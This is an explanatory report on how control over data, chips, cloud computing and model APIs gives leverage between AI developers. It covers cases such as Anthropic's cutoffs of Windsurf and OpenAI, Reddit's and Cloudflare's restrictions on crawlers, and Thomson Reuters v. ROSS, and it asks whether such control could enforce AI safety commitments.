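# Control over access to data, models and computing power as leverage between AI developers and as a means of enforcing AI safety

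## What access control is and when it gives leverage

Access control is one party's power to decide whether another may use something needed to build or sell AI: data, chips, rented computing capacity, a finished model, a place in an app store, or a government licence. A chip supplier has this power over the laboratories that buy from it, and a laboratory has it over the companies that build products on its models. Firms use it mostly for commercial ends, such as getting paid or holding back a competitor, while states use it mostly in the name of national security.

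Control over access gives a party leverage only when the prospect of losing access makes someone else do what they otherwise would not. A seller's leverage depends on whether its customers can buy the same thing elsewhere, not only on how important the product is. The only maker of a minor product may therefore have more leverage than one of several makers of an essential one.

### What a developer needs, and who controls it

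Websites, publishers and online platforms hold most of the text, code and video that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to train large AI models. These holders can block automated collection, sue or sell a licence. Developers also buy data that people label or write to order. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and these include Scale AI supplying data services to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

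Nvidia and AMD design the specialised chips that provide computing power, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Many developers do not own enough chips for their largest training runs, so they rent from compute providers, which hire out chips and data centres. The biggest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Electricity is also scarce, but no single seller decides who gets it. The shortage comes from a queue for grid connections, where a new American power plant waits about five years, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

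Some developers also need a rival's model. A company that makes a coding assistant may train its own model but still send many of its users' requests to a rival's stronger one through an application programming interface (API). An API lets one company's software use another's model, data or service. The model stays on its owner's machines, so the owner can log each request and cut off a customer's access.

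Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it, and nobody can recall the copies, although the developer can withhold the next version. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that open models may also lack long-term support. This matters to a business that has to keep a product running for years.

Customers with API access can also make something close to a copy of a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. They keep the new model after their access ends. This is one reason developers write no-compete clauses into their terms of service, forbidding customers to use a model to build or train a competing one.

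Developers need a way to get their products to users. Apple and Google run the app stores on nearly all phones outside China, and messaging platforms decide whether to allow outside chatbots. Finally, developers need legal permission. A government can require a licence before chips, software or model access go abroad (an export control), or single out one company, as with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

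Akimitsu measured concentration in most of these layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Input | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
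| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators, the chips themselves | one firm, about 86% | not given |
| High-bandwidth memory | one of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | top provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

An 86 percent share implies an index of at least 7,400, so accelerators belong near the top of the table. That share is an analyst estimate, and the figure for models is even less certain. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, and its customers may not resemble large companies with their own contracts. Counting usage also ignores that models are not interchangeable for a customer who needs the strongest one. Cen and colleagues counted documented relationships instead of sales and also found computing hardware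 the most concentrated layer, followed by models and then training data. By both measures, the physical inputs have few sellers, and there are more sellers closer to the user.

An access chokepoint is a point in this chain where one party, or a few, can refuse others. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, argues that a country holds a chokepoint if it controls the only channel for a critical supply, and that no country does if there are several channels. However, several suppliers can still create a chokepoint by agreeing to refuse together.

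### Four ways to control access

Refusing access means never granting it. This can shut a newcomer out of a market, but the newcomer has built nothing that depends on the missing input and can plan around it from the start.

Revocation ends access that a customer already has. By then the customer has written software, trained staff and signed up users on the assumption that supply would continue, so losing access does more damage than being refused it at the start. Advance notice reduces the damage. OpenAI gave the coding tool Cursor more than two months' notice of a cutoff in August 2026, then reversed the decision in December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

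A supplier can keep providing access but attach conditions, such as quantity caps, identity checks, a no-compete clause or required safety testing. A condition is only as strong as the supplier's ability to detect a breach and the customer's fear of the penalty, which is usually loss of access.

Charging a prohibitive price can amount to refusal. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models an export ban as an infinite export tax. Smaller price rises work best on inputs that make up a large share of a product's cost, while refusal can also work on essential inputs that make up a small share. Akimitsu shows that a price rise increases a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so doubling the price of an input that makes up 1 percent of the cost adds about 1 percent. Some chips need the metal gallium, but in such tiny amounts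 that even a huge price rise barely matters, while a cut-off stops production. Rented computing power is a large part of a developer's budget, so a price rise alone can hurt.

### What exclusion costs each side

Suppose a company earns V from its product with a supplier's input and S with the best substitute, meaning the next best thing it could use. Changing over costs K, for rewriting software, moving data, testing everything again and losing some customers on the way. Exclusion then costs the company:

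loss = V − S + K

Cutting off a customer also hurts the supplier. It loses the profit it would have made on those sales, and it risks a lawsuit, a complaint to a competition authority, or retaliation if the customer sells it something else. But it may gain if the excluded company is also a competitor and some of that company's customers switch to the supplier. Suppliers and customers compete often enough in AI for this to matter, because the same firms operate at several points in the supply chain. Google, for example, sells cloud capacity, trains models and distributes applications.

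In a hypothetical example, a company sells an accounting assistant that runs on a laboratory's model, and earns $100m a year after paying for the model. With the best substitute it would earn $90m, and switching would cost a one-time $4m. If the laboratory cut off access, the company would be $14m worse off in the first year, and the laboratory would give up $20m in sales.

The $14m is the most the laboratory can extract. If it demands outside safety tests that would cost the company $5m, the company pays, because that is cheaper than leaving. If it demands that the company drop a feature worth $30m, the company leaves. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that a state's threat gives it power only up to the gap between what the target has if it complies and what it has if it refuses.

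The ceiling also changes with the target's alternatives. If a better open-weight model comes out and raises the substitute's earnings to $97m, exclusion costs only $7m, and the laboratory's $5m demand is only just below the ceiling. If every laboratory with a comparable model refused at once, and the next best model brought in $50m, exclusion would cost $54m. A joint refusal therefore gives far more leverage than any one supplier has. A party can get a similar result alone if it controls several things the target needs. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes the power of dominant states to their ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships.

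Whether the company believes the threat depends partly on how much the laboratory would lose by carrying it out. If all $20m were profit, the laboratory would lose more than the company. If $12m of it pays for computing capacity that the laboratory could use for other customers, the real loss is $8m and the threat is more credible. The economist Albert Hirschman worked this out for trade between countries in 1945. In Eichengreen's account, Hirschman's "influence effect" lets a dominant state arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. A supplier may still accept a loss on one customer to convince the others that its threats are serious, and Clayton and colleagues regard this kind of reputation as the usual solution to the credibility problem.

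They also derive a formula for a whole country. A small economy buys inputs abroad and combines them into one final good, and a dominant state threatens to cut off some of them. The resulting loss, measured as a fall in the logarithm of output, is:

loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the threatened inputs, σ measures how easily other inputs can replace them, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much output grows when all inputs grow together. If the spending share is 10 percent and β is 0.9, output falls by about 9 percent when σ is 2, but only about 2 percent when σ is 6, which means much better substitutes. The formula holds only when σ is above 1. At or below 1, losing any single input halts production, however little the country spent on it. Gallium is in this position, at least until someone builds another source.

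### What a threat can and cannot achieve

A threat to cut off access works best when the demand is specific and not too burdensome, and when the target has no good substitute and is able to comply. Frieden (2026) notes in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* that if a target country's military is blocking a concession, sanctions may achieve nothing unless they affect the military itself. Similarly, threatening one product's API access may not sway a parent company if the owner who makes the decision earns most of their money elsewhere.

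Threats to cut off access also lose force over time. Targets that expect one look for other suppliers or build their own, and Clayton and colleagues count this as a loss of power that happens before anyone carries out a threat. Holders know this, so they tend to resist their customers' attempts to diversify. If a supplier does cut off access and the customer pays to switch, the supplier can bargain only by offering to renew access.

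Full compliance is a poor measure of whether pressure worked. The political scientist David Baldwin argued that it almost never happens, and that the target's behavior should be compared with what it would have done without the pressure. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) adopts his view. By that standard, a partial concession counts as a success, and a delay may too.

Suppliers and governments can also deny access without seeking a concession. A supplier may want to weaken a rival, or a government may want a foreign army to have fewer chips. Such an exclusion is best judged by how much it slowed the target and for how long. Many real cases combine bargaining with the aim of weakening the target, and the public explanation does not always reveal which motive dominated.

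### Weaponized interdependence

Much of the vocabulary for access control by states comes from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global trade and communication networks usually concentrate power, whereas earlier scholars had tended to think these networks spread it by making everyone depend on everyone else. Newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections, and a service grows more useful as more people join it, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. Businesses built the hubs to save money, and governments later discovered that they could use them for leverage.

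A state with authority over a hub gains two powers. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else, is the ability to watch what passes through the hub. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off. A state with a hub on its territory has these powers only if its laws and agencies let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could both watch and block through SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could also watch internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from the internet.

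Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence is about states, and it fits the AI industry unevenly. They distinguish the power that comes from controlling a network hub from the simpler power one party has when another depends on it and has no ready substitute. Most disputes between a laboratory and a customer involve the simpler kind. Chip manufacturing, cloud platforms and app stores look more like hubs because almost everyone goes through them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses a broader definition that covers any "actor" with a useful position in a network, which would include a company.

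The ability to monitor customers deserves as much attention as the ability to cut them off. The owner of an API sees its customers' requests, and a compute provider can see roughly how much capacity a customer uses. Enforcers need such information to tell whether a developer has broken a rule, and the likelihood of detection matters as much to deterrence as the size of the penalty.

This raises two questions for AI policy. The first is whether the power to withhold access could make developers keep their safety commitments, meaning their promises, voluntary or legally required, about testing, safeguards and conditions for release. A developer that would lose its chips or cloud contract for skipping a promised test has a strong reason to run the test, provided that somebody with the power to cut off access is willing to accept the consequences. The second is whether this power mostly protects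 firms that are already large. The companies best placed to enforce a safety rule on AI developers are often their competitors, and they can use the rule as an excuse for foreclosure, the economists' term for denying rivals an input that one controls.

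## Withholding data: websites, platforms and search indexes

Data has far more owners than chips do, so most data owners have little leverage. A laboratory that loses access to one cooking site can train on thousands of others. The exceptions are collections with no close equivalent, such as Reddit's two decades of conversation, the legal summaries on Westlaw or Google's index of the web. Companies also keep the data they have already collected, whereas they lose rented computing power when the provider cuts them off. Revoking access to data therefore mostly withholds what people write afterwards.

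### Which methods bind a company that ignores them

A website that wants to keep out crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, usually starts with robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site. The file lists crawlers by name and states which pages each should leave alone. Two that it often names are GPTBot, which belongs to OpenAI, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free archive of the web many developers train on. Nothing in the file stops a crawler that ignores it. Holders have stronger methods too:

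| Method | How it works | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks named crawlers to stay away | Little in itself in the United States; in the EU the file can reserve the owner's rights |
| Technical blocking | Servers reject requests that look automated | Failed requests; courts disagree about disguised crawlers |
| Login wall | Only account holders see the pages | A contract claim, and possibly one under anti-hacking law |
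| API prices and limits | Bulk access requires a paid key | Loss of the key |
| Contract terms | Forbid copying or AI training | Damages or an injunction, if the company accepted the terms |
| Copyright | The owner sues over copying | Damages or an injunction, unless the copying is fair use |
| Exclusive licence | The holder promises not to sell to others | Nothing directly, since the promise binds only its two parties |

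In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, caught the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers and rotated its network addresses, according to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt. American courts have given little help to site owners who rely on robots.txt alone. When the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring the file, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim in December 2025 and compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

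European law gives robots.txt more weight. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that the EU lets anyone mine lawfully accessible text unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", and that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. In practice, the reservation is usually a line in robots.txt.

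The best-known American case on scraping, hiQ v. LinkedIn, is less favourable to scrapers than its reputation suggests. hiQ Labs analysed public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees would quit, and in 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019, and again in 2022, that collecting pages open to everyone probably does not violate the main American anti-hacking law. But the trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, whose business had already collapsed.

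Contract claims are therefore stronger, provided the scraper accepted the contract. In January 2024 a California judge ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, a seller of scraped data, because Meta's terms did not cover collecting public pages while logged out. A few months later another judge in the same court dismissed a similar suit by X, partly on the ground that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to control over copying. Requiring a login removes the first problem, because users must accept the site's terms to get in.

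Copyright applies whether or not anyone agreed to terms, but how far it restricts AI training is still uncertain. In June 2025, two California judges found that training on books was fair use, which under American law permits some unlicensed copying, but they disagreed about much else. *Training on Trial* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup held in the case against Anthropic that keeping pirated books was infringement, while Judge Vince Chhabria, in the case against Meta, did not treat the unlawful source as decisive. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Chhabria also took seriously the idea that large numbers of AI-written books could harm the market for human ones, which may help authors in later suits.

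### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) was the first large measurement of how websites restrict AI crawlers. It used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to trace changes in restrictions across some 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in these collections that robots.txt restricted AI crawlers from using rose from almost nothing to more than 5 percent. For text from the most actively maintained sites, the share rose to more than a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of one collection, C4. *terms.txt* repeats these figures and adds that sites' robots.txt files and terms of service often contradicted each other.

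The share of sites with restrictions depends heavily on which sites are counted. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample. Later figures also vary with the sample. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 10.6 percent of the million most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5 percent fully blocked CCBot, against 4.0 percent for Google's search crawler. Among leading news sites in ten countries, 48 percent blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

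Lawenda's October 2026 crawl covered 3.4 million sites, both ordinary and popular, in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.7 percent (Germany) and 3.8 percent (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. Most Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from the default settings of a company that hosts online shops, not the shops' owners. When a vendor switched the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 percent of its sites kept it, but at most 2.1 percent opted out when owners had to switch it on themselves. These figures are somewhat too low because Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl, which misses sites that block it. A check against the Slovak domain registry suggested that such lists miss about a third of the opt-outs.

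A small number of hosts can matter more than millions of small sites. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited a large collection of captioned images. Among the 50 domains that supplied the most images, robots.txt files barred GPTBot entirely for about 47 percent of the samples. Blocking can also reduce data quality. Lawenda cites a finding that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, against 9 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys the files would therefore train on a worse selection of news than one that ignores them, unless it buys licences.

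### Twitter and Reddit

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, OpenAI had a licence to Twitter's data, for which it paid about $2 million a year according to the *New York Times*. In December, days after the launch of ChatGPT, Musk announced that he had paused the access and wanted to know more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans. OpenAI says Twitter broke the contract, and cited this again in 2026 to justify cutting off Cursor. Losing the stream of new posts probably did OpenAI little damage, because it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and a model can learn conversational English from many other sources.

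Musk's companies gained more from keeping the posts for themselves. Twitter ended free API access in early 2023 and quoted large customers prices from about $42,000 a month. That summer it required a login to read posts for a time. Musk founded xAI the same year, and it has trained its Grok models on the posts. Since June 2025 the platform's developer terms have forbidden others from training foundation models on them.

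Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit should not give its value to the world's largest companies for free. The stated target was AI companies, but the change first hurt app developers and researchers. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month. At Reddit's price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, its developer faced a bill of about $20 million a year, and he closed the app at the end of June. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive from which researchers and AI developers had been getting Reddit posts for free.

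The large companies paid Reddit for access to its data. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay about $60 million a year, and Reddit said in its stock-market filing that month that its data licences were worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. OpenAI signed a deal in May on undisclosed terms. In mid-2024 Reddit tightened its robots.txt file, after which recent posts disappeared from Bing and other search engines but still appeared on Google. Reddit denied that the Google deal was the cause and said that some search companies would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI.

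In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which had not paid for its data, in a California state court. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had collected users' comments after Reddit asked it to stop, which Anthropic disputed (Fortune, 2025). Reddit's claims rested on contract, trespass, privacy promises to users and misrepresentation rather than copyright, which its users own. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, where copyright law might have overridden those claims, but in March 2026 the federal judge sent it back, holding that copyright did not displace them (Crowell & Moring, 2026). That conflicts with the earlier ruling against X. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the judge as having found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, but the order settled only which court would hear the case, and no court has yet ruled on whether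 Anthropic owes Reddit anything.

In the second suit, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results and sells them, of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages for Perplexity. At the end of July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the suit, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reported. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that Reddit does not own the copyright in the posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. The indirect route matters more for leverage than this objection does, because Reddit can sell exclusive access only if it can also block indirect access, and Google's results pages are the largest source of that.

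### Slack and other people's messages

In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its API terms to forbid outside companies from copying its customers' messages in bulk, keeping them in long-term indexes or training language models on them. The change affected companies such as Glean, which builds a single search tool across all the software an employer uses. Slack also limited commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying an archive of a million messages takes about 46 days.

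Slack's stated reason was the security of customer data in the age of AI. A leaked index of a company's messages would be serious, but Slack also sells its own AI search, and the customer, who owns the messages and bears the risk, might have preferred to decide for itself. In October 2025 Slack offered a partial substitute, an API through which approved tools can search messages live without storing them. Outside tools can still answer questions about Slack messages, but only on Slack's terms, and they cannot easily rank the messages against documents from elsewhere. An employer could avoid these limits only by moving all its staff to another messaging service, and the difficulty of switching gives Slack most of its leverage.

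### Cloudflare and the power of a default

A small website cannot bargain with Google or OpenAI alone. Cloudflare is better placed to do so, because more than 20 percent of web domains use its network and it can block a crawler on behalf of all of them. In July 2025 it began asking new customers whether to block AI crawlers, and introduced Pay Per Crawl, under which a crawler that requests a page receives a "payment required" response with a price. If the crawler's operator agrees to pay, the crawler repeats the request and indicates that it accepts the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page and collects the money for the site.

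In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced stricter Cloudflare defaults for 15 September 2026. On new domains, Cloudflare would block training crawlers and AI agents acting for a user from pages with advertisements, but would still admit search crawlers. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that free accounts would move to the same settings unless their owners opted out. The site owners Lawenda studied rarely changed a vendor's setting, so the default probably matters more than the other available options.

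The difficult case is a crawler that collects pages for both search and AI training. Cloudflare said it would treat Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot according to the strictest rule that applied to each, so a site that blocks training would block Googlebot too. The aim is to make Google use separate crawlers for search and training. Lee and Becker argue that a combined crawler gives established search companies an unfair advantage, because a small site must accept training or vanish from search. But carrying out the threat would badly hurt the sites if Google does not give way, since few can replace the visitors Google sends.

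The market for paid crawling is still small. Pay Per Crawl remained a private beta in December 2025, and Cloudflare announced a new version with the 2026 defaults. Blocking works only against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are public, and ROSS had about ten million of them, but it lacked examples of good answers. Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, had these in its headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law, linked to the passage that supports it. ROSS asked for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal.

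ROSS then bought the material indirectly, through a contractor called LegalEase. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". Its drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS shut down in early 2021. The trial court later found that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

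ROSS also argued that the refusal itself was illegal because Thomson Reuters was forcing people to buy Westlaw's search tools to reach its case-law database. The trial judge rejected these antitrust claims in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thomson Reuters Gets Antitrust Claims Axed in AI Copyright Suit* (2024). On 29 September 2026 the appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed the copyright ruling. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material for a very similar purpose. On 2 December the full court declined to rehear the case, and ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear it, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

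Thomson Reuters v. ROSS is the clearest example of a holder refusing data to a rival and winning. Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS could have paid lawyers to write questions directly from the judicial opinions it already held. That would have been slower and more expensive, but a company with more money might have done it. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search on the headnotes. The decision helps holders most when the developer's product competes directly with the source. It is a weaker precedent against a general chatbot, which, unlike ROSS's system, generates text.

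### Courts and regulators that order sharing

Google has been less successful than Thomson Reuters at keeping others away from its data. It sued SerpApi under the law against circumventing copyright protections, for evading the system that blocks scrapers from its search results. In July 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because Google had not plausibly shown that the system operated with the authority of the people who owned the copyright in the results, as Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains. She dismissed what remained on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google can still block any SerpApi requests it detects.

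An American antitrust court has ordered Google to share search data with competitors. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. More users gave it more data on what people click, which improved its results and brought in more users. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to give "qualified competitors" a one-time snapshot of parts of its search index and some of the data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. AI companies that compete with search can qualify, and Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to postpone the sharing during the appeal.

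The European rule is older and narrower. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, requires Google to offer other search engines its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and with personal data anonymised. Anonymisation has been the main obstacle. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, complained in 2024 that Google's version left out about 99 percent of queries. Rare queries were excluded because they can identify people, but they are also the queries that small search engines handle worst. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what data Google must provide and whether chatbot companies are entitled to it.

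Neither order makes data freely available to everyone. A snapshot of a search index goes out of date within weeks, and a start-up that receives one still has to crawl the web, where many sites allow Googlebot but block other crawlers.

### Who can pay, and what holders ask for

Google can easily afford a licence at $60 million a year, but that is more than the whole budget of most start-ups. A good general model needs data from many holders, so the fees accumulate. News Corp's deal with OpenAI alone was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some news sites disallow the popular AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, except the one whose owner has bought a licence. Developers who can't afford licences have relied on Common Crawl, but publishers who want to stop commercial training block it as well.

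Openly licensed and public-domain text can substitute for withheld data, but models trained on it are some years behind. In 2025 researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text, and trained two small models on it that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which date from 2023. Models of that quality are good enough for research and some products, but these results do not show that anyone could train a leading model on such text alone.

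Data holders have asked for money, attribution, the deletion of users' posts and promises not to compete, but none of those described above made safety testing or safeguards a condition of supply. Musk came closest to doing so when he asked about OpenAI's governance, but he also asked about its revenue and soon started a competitor. The Allen Institute for AI did restrict how people could use Dolma, a large training dataset. It released Dolma in 2023 under a licence that prohibited uses such as weapons and surveillance, then switched to a permissive licence the next year.

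Data licences are hard to use for enforcing AI safety, partly because the seller cannot see what happens after delivery. Reddit, for example, cannot tell from outside whether a licensee tested its model before release. Only a holder that supplies a continuing feed could cut off access after a breach, and it would lose its fee by doing so. Judge Amit Mehta's order in the Google search case does set conditions on access. A company must accept regular data-security and privacy audits and pose no risk to national security before Google has to share data with it. The audits protect the search data but do not cover the models that a competitor trains on it.

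## Cutting a competitor off from a model

A developer can cut off API access to its model within minutes, unlike access to a dataset it has already delivered. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut off rivals, as well as customers that a rival was acquiring. Publicly, they mostly cited violations of their terms and copying of their models, although each cutoff also served a commercial interest.

### How a cutoff works

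The legal basis for cutting off a competitor is usually a no-compete clause. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), forbid customers to use its Claude models "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's terms for its Gemini API forbid using it "to develop models that compete with the Services".

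Anthropic's clause is the broadest of the three because it covers products as well as models. Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, so on a literal reading the clause could apply to any company that builds a coding assistant on Claude. Many of these companies are among Anthropic's best customers, and Anthropic enforces the clause against only a few of them. Customers therefore have to guess when Anthropic will treat them as competitors.

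Developers can search their own request logs for breaches of their terms, and often link accounts to a company through email addresses, payment details and network addresses. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off engineers at Elon Musk's AI company xAI after finding they were using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). An xAI co-founder told staff that the team would accept lower productivity for a while and speed up work on its own coding models.

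A change of ownership is easier to notice. In April, four months before the purchase closed, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor. Large customers often have custom contracts with a change-of-control clause, which lets the supplier end the contract if the customer gets a new owner. OpenAI's contract with Cursor included this right, but OpenAI could use it only for a limited time after the purchase.

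The contract also sets the notice period. Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than five days' notice in 2025, while OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days in 2026. European rules on switching cloud providers do not help customers who are cut off, because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

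The shutoff can be partial. A developer may cut a customer's capacity, or keep supplying current models but withhold new ones. Some access usually survives even a full shutoff:

| Remaining route | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own API keys | Each user pays the developer directly and enters the key in the tool | Users lose the tool's bundled price, and some features may not work |
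| Cloud resellers | A cloud company such as Amazon or Google hosts the model and sells access | Capacity may be short, and the developer can restrict resale |
| Ordinary subscriptions | Staff of the excluded company use the public chatbot | Too slow for large-scale work, and the terms still apply |
| Testing exception | The developer lets a rival use the model for benchmarks and safety tests | The developer decides what counts as testing |

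### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers choose among several developers' models, and Claude was a popular choice. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May, it did not give Windsurf direct access to them. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude models, although Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

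Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the model, but could not get enough for everyone. It withdrew Claude from free users, let others use their own API keys, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Gemini was a reasonable substitute for many programming tasks, so most of the damage came from having only a few days' notice. In the leverage formula, V − S was moderate, but the short notice made the switching cost K high.

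Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons for limiting Windsurf's access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and he thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was expected to buy Windsurf. The shortage was real and explains why Anthropic had to limit some customers. The expected purchase better explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf, since Cursor needed the same scarce capacity and Kaplan said Anthropic expected to work with Cursor for a long time.

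OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google hired Windsurf's leaders and paid about $2.4 billion, mostly for a licence to its technology, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. Cognition then announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again. The loss of Claude probably did not cause OpenAI's deal to collapse, since press reports attributed the collapse to a dispute over whether Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, would get rights to Windsurf's technology. But the episode showed other coding companies that they could lose access to Claude if they sold themselves to a rival of Anthropic, which would make them less valuable to that rival.

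### OpenAI, August 2025

Anthropic next cut off OpenAI itself. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to dangerous requests, such as those involving child sexual abuse material or self-harm. On 1 August 2025, days before OpenAI released GPT-5, news broke that Anthropic had revoked the access. According to Crouse, an Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch, in "direct violation of our terms of service".

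OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Both companies' accounts could be true. Learning that Claude fixes a certain kind of bug better than GPT-5 helps OpenAI improve GPT-5, even if none of Claude's answers enter its training data. But if that counts as building a competing product, nearly every comparison between rival models breaks Anthropic's terms, and AI companies routinely make such comparisons.

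Anthropic had a strong commercial motive for the cutoff, since Claude Code led the market for AI coding tools and OpenAI was reportedly aiming GPT-5 at the same users. OpenAI did not retaliate, but the cutoff probably gained Anthropic little. OpenAI had finished most of the work on GPT-5, which it released on 7 August, and could still try Claude through other routes.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse understood this as a promise to OpenAI, while The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI described its own use as benchmarking for progress and safety, so the exception is hard to apply unless the two companies agree on what counts as testing.

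### Cursor, August to December 2026

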